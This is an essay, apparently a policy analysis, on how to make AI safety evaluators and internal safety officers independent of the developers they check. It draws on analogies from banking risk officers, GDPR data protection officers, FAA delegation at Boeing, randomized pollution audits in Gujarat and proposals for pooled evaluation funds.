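| Public account of the working conditions | Reporting terms still undecided in September | Promised by Transluce and Apollo |

The ban on other business would be the hardest condition to apply widely. Most large consulting and accounting firms now use AI models and advise clients on them, so a strict ban would exclude nearly every organisation that could hire hundreds of evaluators quickly. The nonprofits that would remain are far smaller. Anthropic could reasonably argue that an evaluator with enough staff and a conflict of interest is better than an independent one that is understaffed.

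That argument is stronger for some tasks than others. Accenture could run thousands of routine tests under published scoring rules, and another evaluator could repeat a sample of them to check the results. Accenture's commercial interest in Claude would matter more when someone had to decide whether an ambiguous result was alarming or whether to make it public. Anthropic could give those decisions to an organisation that doesn't sell Claude, such as METR if their talks succeed. Accenture could also separate Faculty's evaluators from its Claude business, with different managers and bonuses that don't depend on sales, but the two groups would still have the same shareholders.

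The most useful changes to OpenAI's pilot would cost little money. OpenAI could let Transluce publish results on internal models after a delay, let employees contact Apollo in confidence, and commit to the next round of access before reading the first report. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027. Its list of requests that OpenAI refused should then show more clearly than any announcement how much OpenAI was willing to let it see.

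## Safety officers on the developer's payroll

OpenAI's embedded evaluators will leave after a few months at most, but its own safety employees work there all year and know far more, including which tests the company cut short to meet a deadline. However, a safety employee depends on a single company, which sets their pay and can fire them. The managers who hold this power are often the ones whose decisions the employee has to check.

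An accounting firm with 21 clients who pay equal fees loses about 5% of its revenue if one leaves, but a safety officer who leaves Northgate over a disagreement loses her whole income until she finds another job. Her reputation protects her a little, since experienced safety researchers are scarce and some companies would respect one who had stood up to her managers.

Safety staff are a small minority in the industry. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. A business intelligence firm compiled the estimate from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. The first three companies called it too low but wouldn't supply their own figures. Most of these staff presumably do research or build safeguards, and few have a formal say over a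 release.

### What a delay would cost the officer

Suppose Northgate's safety officer earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million in shares that she forfeits if she leaves before they vest. After reading Alder's report on the new model, she wants to delay the release for three months while engineers improve the safeguards.

A delay might let a rival get ahead and reduce the value of Northgate's shares by 2 per cent, which would cost her $60,000. Her shares also give her some reason to be careful. If releasing the model now added a 1 per cent chance of an accident that halved Northgate's value, the release would cost her $15,000 on average. But she would lose almost no money if an accident hurt thousands of strangers and barely moved the share price.

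The risk of losing her job matters much more. If insisting on the delay raised her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and she needed six months to find equally good work, she would be risking $200,000 in salary as well as the $3 million in shares. Altogether, the delay would cost her about $359,000 on average, nearly a year's salary. The table shows how other terms would change that figure.

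| Form of the $3 million | If Northgate dismisses her | Average cost to her of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | She forfeits them | $359,000 |
| Shares | She keeps them | $65,000 |
| Fixed sum in cash | She forfeits it | $320,000 |
| Fixed sum in cash | She keeps it | $20,000 |

Switching from shares to cash barely helps on its own, because she would still lose the money if she lost the job. Letting her keep the shares after a dismissal removes more than four fifths of her loss. But Northgate would want an exception for serious misconduct, and her protection would then depend heavily on who decides what counts as misconduct. The example also overstates her loss if a new employer would replace the shares.

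Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. AI companies routinely pay their own safety staff partly in equity, which can affect what staff say even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that its documents let it cancel their vested equity if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

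### Data protection officers in Europe

European privacy law protects data protection officers from the employers they monitor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or process sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint such an officer. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it obeys the law and deals with the regulator. Article 38 forbids the employer to instruct the officer on these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of the employer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

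An employer can still dismiss the officer for another reason, or claim to. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its data protection officer after about six months, saying it was moving the work to an outside firm. German law allows such a dismissal only for a grave reason, even if it is unrelated to the officer's data protection work. The EU's Court of Justice held that countries may add this protection to the GDPR's, provided they don't make employers keep officers who lack the necessary skills or fail to do the job. In a country that hasn't added it, an officer who loses the post in a reorganisation may have to argue that the reorganisation was a pretext.

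In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court considered an officer who also chaired the works council, which represents employees. It held that an officer has a conflict of interest if his other post involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because he would then be checking his own decisions. Germany's Federal Labour Court later applied this test and found the posts of officer and works council chair incompatible.

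A similar law for AI could forbid Northgate to tell its safety officer what to conclude about a model, and bar her from running the team that trains it. But a data protection officer can't forbid anything, and his employer may ignore his advice and risk a fine. A safety officer who could delay a release worth billions of dollars would face much more pressure, and managers would look harder for a reason the law allows to dismiss her.

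### Risk officers in banks

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff according to how well they do their own jobs, regardless of the results of the units they check. The person who limits a trader's risks, for example, can't receive a bonus that rises with the profits of that trader's desk. The head of risk can take concerns directly to the bank's supervisory board and can't be removed without its approval. The directive still allows control staff to own shares in the bank, and it requires senior employees to take at least half of any large bonus in shares or similar instruments.

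HBOS, a British bank, shows why removal matters. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, warned that the bank's sales culture was getting out of control, and lost his job in 2004. HBOS replaced him with a sales manager. Its auditor, KPMG, investigated his complaint and found that the bank had acted properly, but KPMG had an interest in keeping HBOS as a client. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. James Crosby, who was chief executive when Moore was dismissed, denied Moore's account but resigned from the financial regulator's board after Moore gave that account to Parliament.

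Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) examined whether strong risk officers usually make banks safer, using data on 72 listed American banking groups. They built an index of each group's risk management based on factors such as whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

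"Tail risk" here means the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

This doesn't prove that risk officers made the difference, because a cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for lasting differences between banks, but a board that became more cautious might have started doing both at once. Their index also treats high pay as a sign of the officer's rank, and it doesn't show whether paying that officer in cash or shares works better.

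Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that, during the financial crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. More cautious banks may have been the ones that chose to have the officer report to the board, so here too the cause is in doubt. Still, a reporting line to the board takes little to set up, so it is worth copying even on fairly modest evidence.

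### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, has long let some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a newer system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted about 1,500 employees in Boeing's unit for this work and about 45 people in the FAA office that supervised it.

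The FAA at first gave the unit responsibility for 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, the unit had 79 of 91. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, false readings from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cites Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the certification simple. For instance, it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

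The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

Pressure on these employees doesn't explain the whole failure. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't know how much it had changed, so even independent engineers might have missed the danger. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it.

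Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks for this work, though the manufacturer still pays them. Managers who interfere with these employees can face fines, and the law gives manufacturers' employees the whistleblower protection that airline workers already had. An expert panel created under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

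If a government ever accepted the signature of Northgate's safety officer in place of its own inspection, she would have the same conflict of interest, because Northgate could still decide her pay rises even if a regulator had approved her appointment.

### Who can stop a release at an AI company

No American law gives an AI developer's safety officer a protected post, so each company designs its own arrangements. The table is based on documents and statements that the companies and state officials published up to 2025.

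| Person or body | Who appoints and removes | Pay or financial stake | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Paid by Anthropic, and the officer named in 2024 is a co-founder | Decides jointly with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own members choose their successors | Members can't have a financial stake in Anthropic | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
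| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Members are Foundation directors, and the Foundation owns part of the company | Can require a delay |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Paid by OpenAI | Recommends, and the leadership decides |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google | Paid by Google | Review and approve safety plans |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under the version published in May 2025, the officer and the chief executive jointly judged whether safeguards were good enough, but the policy had no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Employees could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer went to the board. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, as it has several times.

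In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He knows the models well and is probably harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But Forbes has estimated each co-founder's stake at billions of dollars, far more than the $3 million in the example. A test like the one in *X-FAB Dresden* would also count against him, because a chief scientist helps decide what the company builds and would then judge whether it is safe.

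Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has fewer financial conflicts than a safety officer on the company's payroll, but it also has less direct power. Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the company's directors over time, and those directors could replace a chief executive who ignored serious risks. That process would be slow if a risky release were only a week away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

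OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It has four members and can demand a delay until the company meets safety conditions, according to Zimo's *On može zaustaviti AI*, a Croatian-language report of an Associated Press interview. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He isn't on the company's own board, but he can attend its meetings and see its safety information. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this oversight a condition of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, so the company can't easily abolish it. Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a model.

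When the restructuring took effect, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who choose the committee share responsibility for the company's profits. OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers can fail in a crisis. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that three directors who had focused on safety lost their seats.

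Managers can weaken internal checks without dismissing anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain. Outsiders can't easily check which account is more accurate. A reorganisation is also harder to challenge than a dismissal because it may have good reasons.

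Google DeepMind has no close equivalent to the Trust or to OpenAI's committee. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council may approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. For some dangers, the company plans to release a model widely only after such a body accepts the case that the model is safe. The councils' members are insiders, so Google holds all five levers over them.

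### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, whom the press identified as the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. All three did oversight work, but there is no public evidence that any of them could block a release.

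Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked all three researchers to unlock their personal phones in September. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear, which could mean they were hiding something or just being careful about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* names the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, who had also investigated the Hugging Face attack. It reports that the inquiry began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

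Two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He told his followers he thought OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

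Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They deny being the source of the September article, which they say damaged their work. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. By their account, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to end it when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

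OpenAI has given a different account. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, which reproduces the statement. They said the breach went beyond what the letter described and was unrelated to raising safety concerns. But OpenAI's first statement had connected part of the misconduct to work involving an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

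A central disagreement is whether the rules were clear. The letter says the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. OpenAI could support its side by publishing the rules that applied in August and September, without revealing anything about its models or the three employees. Clear rules are possible. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October, it told staff to share information with the team but excluded some categories, including model architectures.

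The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its model designs, and it may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. OpenAI also tolerated a good deal of open criticism. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition to slow down the development of frontier AI, so signing can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. However, dismissing three prominent people without a written explanation could be enough to discourage criticism, whatever the company's motive, because other employees would have to guess what might get them dismissed.

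OpenAI has said it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping its promise on embedded evaluators. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He considers clear and generous rules on contact with outside organisations an important early test.

A rule like the one for heads of risk at European banks would have helped both sides. If OpenAI had needed its Safety and Security Committee's approval to dismiss safety staff, people outside management would have had to see the evidence first. They could have asked whether the rules existed at the time, whether the researchers knew about them, and whether colleagues who did the same things had kept their jobs. Even a short public statement from the committee answering those questions would be more informative than either side's account.

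### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models in place until independent oversight exists. Their letter can't oblige him to do either. Ordinary American whistleblower laws offer limited help, because they mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law.

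California narrowed this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and regularly update anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

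That burden of proof would help an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company has most of the documents. But the protection depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who told a METR researcher about a disabled monitoring system might have no claim under it.

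The EU's AI Act extended the bloc's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. These rules cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They also protect people who go public after the authorities fail to act on a report, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. However, they apply to breaches of the law, so an employee worried about a lawful but reckless release would have less protection.

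California could improve its law by adding embedded evaluators to those who may receive a protected report. Developers would still need to keep their designs secret, so lawmakers could limit the protection to information about a serious danger and require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. An employee could then tell an evaluator where to look without working out whether the conversation might cost her $3 million in shares.

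## Taking payment and appointment away from the developer

Rules on dismissal make an overseer harder to punish, but the developer still pays and usually chooses the overseer. Some reformers would take both powers away from the developer. The best test of that idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid, then measured the pollution again to check whether the auditors had reported it truthfully.

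### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

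In practice the audits were close to worthless. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

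The researchers worked with the regulator to run a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit and picked about half at random for the new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor was paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Engineering college staff then visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and checked a random fifth of the readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

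In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee didn't change.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent of the colleges' repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

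The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were assigned and checked, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

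The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Gujarat's regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it took or threatened such steps in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits influenced the plants that expected someone to act on them. Similarly, an honest report on a dangerous AI model could change very little if nobody has the power to delay the model's release.

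Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because the estimates rest on strong assumptions about the harm each unit of pollution does. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment part of its ordinary audit rules.

### Why the result doesn't show that pooled funding works alone

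Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much any one change contributed to the improvement. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some of them would probably fail on their own. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors known to be lenient would still have won business. If the researchers had raised the fee without checking the work, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

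When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling throughout the first year. That suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise check at one of them, so the checks probably had an effect of their own.

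Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply clothes and other goods to large brands. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. This is consistent with payment influencing what auditors report, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

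An AI levy without repeat checks would be a different reform from the one that worked in Gujarat, and those checks are harder to run when there is less agreement on how to measure the result. A chimney's emissions can be measured against a fixed limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, whereas Alder counted six successes in 40 attempts. If the model's true success rate is exactly 15 per cent, a second firm that repeated the 40 attempts would get between two and ten successes about 96 per cent of the time, so a result of three wouldn't show that Alder had exaggerated. The second firm might also use better prompts and succeed 20 times, which would show that Alder had missed something but not why.

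An AI audit is in one way easier to check than a pollution audit, because pollution changes from day to day while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A checker can rerun Alder's prompts on the same system and read Alder's records. That would expose invented or omitted results, but it wouldn't settle whether "limited" or "serious" was the right word.

Gujarat's auditors were mostly reporting numbers they hadn't measured, rather than making close calls. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that different incentives can stop deliberate falsification, but weaker evidence about unconscious bias. Random assignment should still help with unconscious bias, because an evaluator who didn't compete for Northgate's business and can't be sure of getting it again has less reason to hope that Northgate's model is safe.

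### Four ways to break the link

Reformers have suggested several designs for separating an overseer from the company it checks, and they remove different powers.

| Design | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the overseer | Influence the company may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy with assigned evaluators | All developers, through a shared charge | The fund, by lot or track record | Pressure on the fund's managers |
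| Direct public funding | Taxpayers | A government body | Lobbying over the body's budget and leaders |
| Endowed trust | The company, in advance | Trustees, or the overseers themselves | The size and timing of the next gift |
| Company pays, government selects | The company being checked | A public body | Nominating candidates or negotiating fees |

Under all four, the developer may still control access. Other industries' experience helps show which of the remaining kinds of influence matter.

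### Assigned credit ratings

The US Senate once voted to have sellers of complicated securities, such as bundles of mortgages, pay for an initial rating without choosing the agency that gave it. Senator Al Franken proposed the plan in May 2010, while Congress was rewriting financial law after the crash. Sellers would have had to apply to a new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with investors' representatives in the majority. The board would have assigned an agency by lottery or by a method that considered past accuracy. Sellers could have bought more ratings elsewhere, but they could no longer have hidden the opinion of an agency they hadn't picked.

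The amendment passed by 64 votes to 35, with support from both parties. The House had passed no such rule, and the negotiators who merged the two chambers' bills replaced the amendment with a study. The final law required the SEC to create an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public round table. It took place in May 2013, but the SEC has never set up the system.

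Opponents argued that agencies might stop trying to improve, because an assigned agency would get work even if investors thought little of it. They also argued that investors might treat an assigned rating as officially approved, when Congress was trying to make them rely less on ratings. Finally, they said someone would have to set fees and judge accuracy, which is hard to do quickly because a highly rated security may take years to default.

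The worry about lazy agencies is reasonable if a pure lottery decides who gets the work. It is weaker if better agencies get more work, as the amendment allowed, or if the fund pays for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The delay in learning who was right is a more serious problem, and it also applies to AI. The plan also faced political opposition from the large rating agencies, which had a lot of revenue at stake, while each investor would have gained only a little. Its supporters lost their best chance when Congress left the decision to a study.

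### Monitors for companies that break the law

American prosecutors sometimes agree not to prosecute a company for a crime if it reforms and accepts an independent monitor. The company pays the monitor, who may spend years examining its records and interviewing its staff. This arrangement seems to use the company's money without letting it choose the monitor.

A public official can also choose badly. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, settled a kickback case against Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints, and picked John Ashcroft's consulting firm as the company's monitor. Ashcroft had been Christie's boss as attorney general. His firm's contract was worth between $28 million and $52 million over 18 months. After members of Congress objected, the Justice Department told prosecutors to have a committee vet monitors and a senior official approve them.

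The company now usually nominates several candidates, and the department accepts one or asks for more names. This guards against favouritism by prosecutors, but it gives the company back some of its power to choose. A lawyer who wants to be a monitor again has to stay acceptable to companies as well as to the government.

The reports also tend to stay secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the public had no right to see the monitor's report on the bank HSBC, which had admitted failing to stop money laundering. The government can also stop requiring a monitor. A 2024 proposal to settle the criminal case over Boeing's 737 MAX included an independent monitor, but the 2025 agreement let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead. For government selection to protect AI evaluators, a law would have to define when a developer must accept a government-selected evaluator, rather than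 leave that decision to each new administration.

### Companies that pay their regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from the companies whose medicines it reviews. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years because the agency had too few staff. In fiscal year 2025, a company owed about $4.3 million for a new drug application with clinical data. The company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the agency chooses which of its employees do the review, so reviewers don't lose a client if they reject an application.

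But the industry gained influence over the timetable for reviews. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with drug companies. One goal is to decide most standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting the file. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose most of its money for reviewing drugs, so it has good reason to keep the companies in favor of renewal.

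Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn argued in 2008 that deadlines had made some approvals less safe. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a new warning on the label. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the corrected results weren't statistically significant. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. But those drugs may have been harder cases from the start, which would explain both the slow reviews and the later safety problems.

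Faster reviews also have benefits. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs. The fees may well have done more good than harm. Still, they show that people who pay for reviews can influence them without choosing the reviewers or bribing anyone.

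An AI fund would face the same pressure, since developers care about release dates at least as much as drug companies do. A short timetable could cut testing well below what an evaluator recommends. SecureBio had four days with a model when its own standard suggested 20. A fund that paid generously but let developers negotiate the length of each test would repeat the FDA's main weakness. The fund would do better to set minimum testing times itself and to get its income through a permanent law.

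### Public testers

Governments can avoid developer fees altogether by employing testers at taxpayers' expense, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine settings, including aviation safety, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, uncertain or expensive to check, and where auditors needed sensitive information.

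Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require looking inside the model. Under their proposal, private firms supervised by the government could audit security and management and run tests that only involve asking a model questions. Stein and colleagues think large jurisdictions such as the United States or the European Union might each need hundreds of public staff.

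This is a sensible division, but the study describes how other industries arrange their audits without measuring whether those arrangements work. It also treats a private auditor appointed by government as a compromise. Such a firm has a reason to do good work because the government can reappoint it. But public tendering is slow, and a model may be out of date before a contract is signed. A fund with a list of approved firms could respond faster.

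### A trust that can't take its money back

Meta, then called Facebook, tried another design for its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2019 it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff. The company can't reclaim the money if it dislikes a ruling, and the trustees can't remove a member for deciding a case a certain way. Facebook chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other original members, but the board has a large say over later appointments.

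The board has criticised the company in public. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the suspension was indefinite and had no clear standard behind it. Later that year it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by prominent users. Secure funding evidently helped the board to speak up, but it didn't ensure that Facebook gave the board full information.

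Meta also decides how much influence its board has. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. Three months later the board said Meta had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure.

The trust was also never large enough to last indefinitely. Facebook said that the original $130 million should cover about six years, or roughly $22 million a year, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. If a trust could safely spend 4 per cent of its assets each year, it would need about $540 million to pay out $22 million a year indefinitely. A leading AI developer could afford that. But a smaller trust that needs topping up every few years creates a renewal problem much like Alder's, with a longer gap between decisions. The developer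 could reduce this problem by committing to the next contribution several years before the money runs out.

### Proposals for AI

The plan by Koivula and Tlaie (2025) is the most specific of the AI proposals. Leading developers would pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Charities could also contribute. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

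An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling their money. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to start the fund. Their model is Germany's TÜV inspection system, which began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. That history is encouraging, but an AI developer bears less of the possible damage than a boiler owner, who could lose his own building. A voluntary association of developers therefore has less reason to insist on strict inspectors. The Forum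 could collect the first contributions, but it shouldn't choose the assessors.

Anthropic also wants pooled or government funding eventually, and it acknowledged when it hired Accenture that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Its support for this is more credible because a levy would cost it money and limit its choice of evaluators. But until such a fund exists, direct payment also suits a company that wants to keep choosing its evaluators.

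Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to fund audits jointly. She told Jefferson Public Radio that audits paid for by individual AI companies could repeat the mistakes of credit rating before 2008. She also wants evaluators to share their results so that their peers can judge the work, which would serve part of the purpose of Gujarat's repeat checks at little cost. Mixed funding has an advantage over a pure levy because neither the companies nor the government could close the fund by withdrawing, but it also gives both a claim to influence the fund.

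### A levy with invented figures

Suppose a law creates a $200 million fund and requires five developers to pay for it in proportion to what they spend on computing.

| Developer | Yearly computing spend | Share of the levy | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | $40 billion | 40% | $80 million |
| Eastmere | $25 billion | 25% | $50 million |
| Calderon | $20 billion | 20% | $40 million |
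| Harrowby | $10 billion | 10% | $20 million |
| Finchley | $5 billion | 5% | $10 million |

The charge works out at 0.2 per cent of computing spend, about four times the rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for capital spending. The law would have to count rented computing as well as the developers' own data centres, or Northgate could cut its bill by renting from a cloud company.

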